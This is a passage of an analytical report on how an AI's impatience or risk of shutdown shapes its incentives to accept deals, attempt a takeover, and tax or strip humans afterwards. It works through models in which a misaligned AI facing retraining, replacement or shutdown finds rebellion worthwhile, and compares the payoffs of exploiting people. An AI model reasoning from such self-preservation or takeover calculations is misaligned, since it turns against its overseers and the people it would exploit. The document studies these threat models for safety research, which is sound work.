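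An impatient AI might be unusually willing to confess. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib, who thinks confession could be a bad deal for an AI, because its developers might then modify it or keep it out of use. An AI that cares little about next year loses less from this than a patient one.

### How large would the payment have to be?

Whether impatience makes an AI more or less dangerous depends largely on whether there is a limit to the resources it wants. Forethought considers an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and has an even chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it trying. If the AI discounts by 10% a year and a takeover would take ten years to pay off, the offer falls to about 18% of the universe's value, provided people hand it over immediately.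 At that rate, an AI that wants as many stars as possible would value the whole reachable universe about as much as 100 stars now, so people would have to hand over about 18 stars immediately (calculated here), which nobody could do.

Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI with wealth w has utility

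u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

with w in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI wins. The AI gives itself a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. It then prefers a payment of about $394 to an attempt on the universe. If people pay after five years and the AI discounts money by 10% a year, the price rises to about $633.

Impatience makes this deal more expensive without making rebellion less attractive, because the AI discounts money and a takeover brings so much that the discounted amount is still practically unlimited. If the AI discounted utility instead, a 50% chance of a successful takeover in ten years would have a utility of 0.18, and people could outbid it with an immediate payment of only about $45 (calculated here). Greenblatt's claim that impatient AIs are easier to buy off is therefore true for some preferences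 but not others.

There is little evidence on how AIs respond to offers. Transformer describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who offered the language model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objections to Fish. A test of impatience would also have to vary when the donation was made.

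### When the hurry comes from danger

An AI under human control may also be in a hurry because its developers could shut it down, retrain it or replace it. A successful takeover would remove most of that risk, so this kind of effective impatience can make a takeover more attractive to the AI.

Suppose an AI wants only to keep one program running and can try to take over now with an even chance of success. It has no time preference, but its hazard rate is 30% a year under human control and would be 1% a year after a takeover. If the AI obeys, the program will run for 3.3 years on average. A successful takeover would raise that average to 100 years, so an even chance of one is worth 50 years, and rebelling serves the AI's goal better.

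Now suppose the AI is in no danger but discounts the future by 30% a year. Obeying is still worth the equivalent of 3.3 years, and a successful takeover is worth the same, because the AI gets the same program either way. An even chance of success is worth only 1.7 years, so the AI should obey (calculated here). Only the AI in danger has a reason to rebel, even though both act as if they discounted the future by 30% a year while people are in charge.

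After a takeover, time preference and the risks of delay have the reverse effect on people. The AI that was in danger now has a hazard rate of 1% a year, so it loses 0.083% of its expected value by waiting a month. The AI with the time preference would lose 2.5%. This assumes that people were the main danger and that the takeover removed it.

An AI in danger of being replaced should rebel only if its chance of success is above about 3.3% (calculated here). With a 1% chance, rebellion would be worth only one year to the AI, so it should obey. This supports the case for making deals early, while AIs are weak and have good reason to fear replacement.

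An AI that expects to grow stronger also has to choose when to act. An AI with a 20% chance of success now and a 30% chance in a year should wait if it has more than a two-thirds chance of getting through the year unchanged. Time preference can also lead it to act early, but in this case only at rates above about 41% a year (calculated here). An early attempt is more likely to fail, which would be better for people than a later success, although Greenblatt notes that failed attempts could also kill many people.

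The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* why bargaining is hard when power is shifting. War destroys resources, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing on how to divide them. But if one side is growing stronger, neither can trust that today's terms will last. Goldstein is mostly concerned with AIs gaining power over people, whereas an individual AI that expects to be obsolete within a year is about to lose its bargaining power. That gives it a reason to offer to cooperate now in exchange for something it wants, and to fight now if nobody will make a deal.

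Some dangers an AI faces would discourage it from attempting a takeover. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who face a risk of human extinction become more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding extinction. An AI with a slow plan for taking power might be in a similar position. With a hazard rate of 30% a year, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting through a ten-year plan (calculated here). A danger that continued after the takeover, such as value drift, would also reduce what the AI could expect to gain.

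### Taxing people instead of stripping them

Patience could protect people after a takeover even if the AI cared nothing about them, provided they had something to sell. Thompson, an economist, argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. An AI that holds all the power already meets the first two, so whether the worst outcome happens depends on how patient the AI is.

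In Thompson's model, people produce something the AI wants, such as zinc, and the AI can take as much as it likes. It has three possible payoffs:

- **S** is what it gets by stripping people of everything at once.
- **T** is what it gets in each period by taxing them, which leaves them enough to keep producing.
- **s** is what it gets in each later period from the remnants, if it has already stripped them.

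S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. Let β be the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one period later. Taxing for ever is worth T + βT + β²T and so on, which adds up to T / (1 − β). Stripping is worth S now, plus s in every later period. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T / (1 − β) ≥ S + βs / (1 − β)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − β and rearranging gives the condition

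β ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose an AI can either strip people of their resources, which yields 10 now (S) and 2 in each later period (s), or tax them, which yields 6 in every period (T). Let β be the weight the AI gives to a gain one period away, relative to the same gain now. By this report's calculations, taxing is worth at least as much to the AI as stripping if β is at least 0.5. With a β of 0.9, the AI values taxing at 60 and stripping at 28, so it taxes. With a β of 0.2, it values taxing at 7.5 and stripping at 10.5, so it strips.

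How patient this requires the AI to be depends on the length of a period. A β of 0.5 means a discount rate of 69% a year if a period is a year, but only 6.9% if it is a decade. With the same three payoffs, an AI that discounts by 10% a year would tax people if a period is a year and strip them if it is a decade.

But the payoffs should change with the length of the period, because a tax of 6 a year is ten times as much as a tax of 6 a decade. If income arrives continuously, the AI should tax people when its yearly discount rate is no higher than the extra yearly income from taxing, divided by what it could seize at once. If it could seize 10 now, and taxing brought in 0.4 a year more than the remnants would, the limit would be 4% a year (calculated here).

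That is more than 3,000 times the rate at which an AI with a motive of one millionth would refuse a month's delay. Having work worth taxing could therefore protect people from a much more impatient AI than a tiny amount of concern for them could, though their lives might still be miserable. Thompson accepts that his model also covers enslavement, but argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.

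Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on unless the AI paid them in advance. The AI pays if β is at least I / E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what it gets by trading with them. If I is 4 and E is 5, the AI pays if β is at least 0.8, while a less patient AI ignores people.

Being ignored is a tolerable outcome in the model, but it would be fatal during an industrial boom that made Earth unlivable. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to pollute less. They would need something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

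### When machines do everything better

Thompson's result depends on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. An AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do but still leave that work to them, because its computing power could be more useful for designing nanomachines.

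This works only while the AI cannot easily replace people. Once it can build simple zinc-making machines, it must compare people's taxes with what machines could produce using the same land and energy. In the model, that raises s, because the AI's income after stripping people now includes the machines' output. If s rises from 2 to 5, the required β rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At 6, β would have to be 1, meaning no discounting, and at 7 no amount of patience is enough (calculated here).

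Patience then makes the AI more dangerous to people. When s is 7, stripping is worth 4 more than taxing to an AI that cares only about the present, and 13 more to one with a β of 0.9 (calculated here). The patient AI has more to gain from replacing people because it also values the extra output in later years.

Sparing people could delay a misaligned AI, but while robots are scarce, people's work could make up for that delay. If the AI's industry doubles every year, labour that adds about 6% to its starting size would cancel out a month's delay, however impatient the AI is. Ten years later, the same amount of labour would save the AI less than an hour (calculated here).
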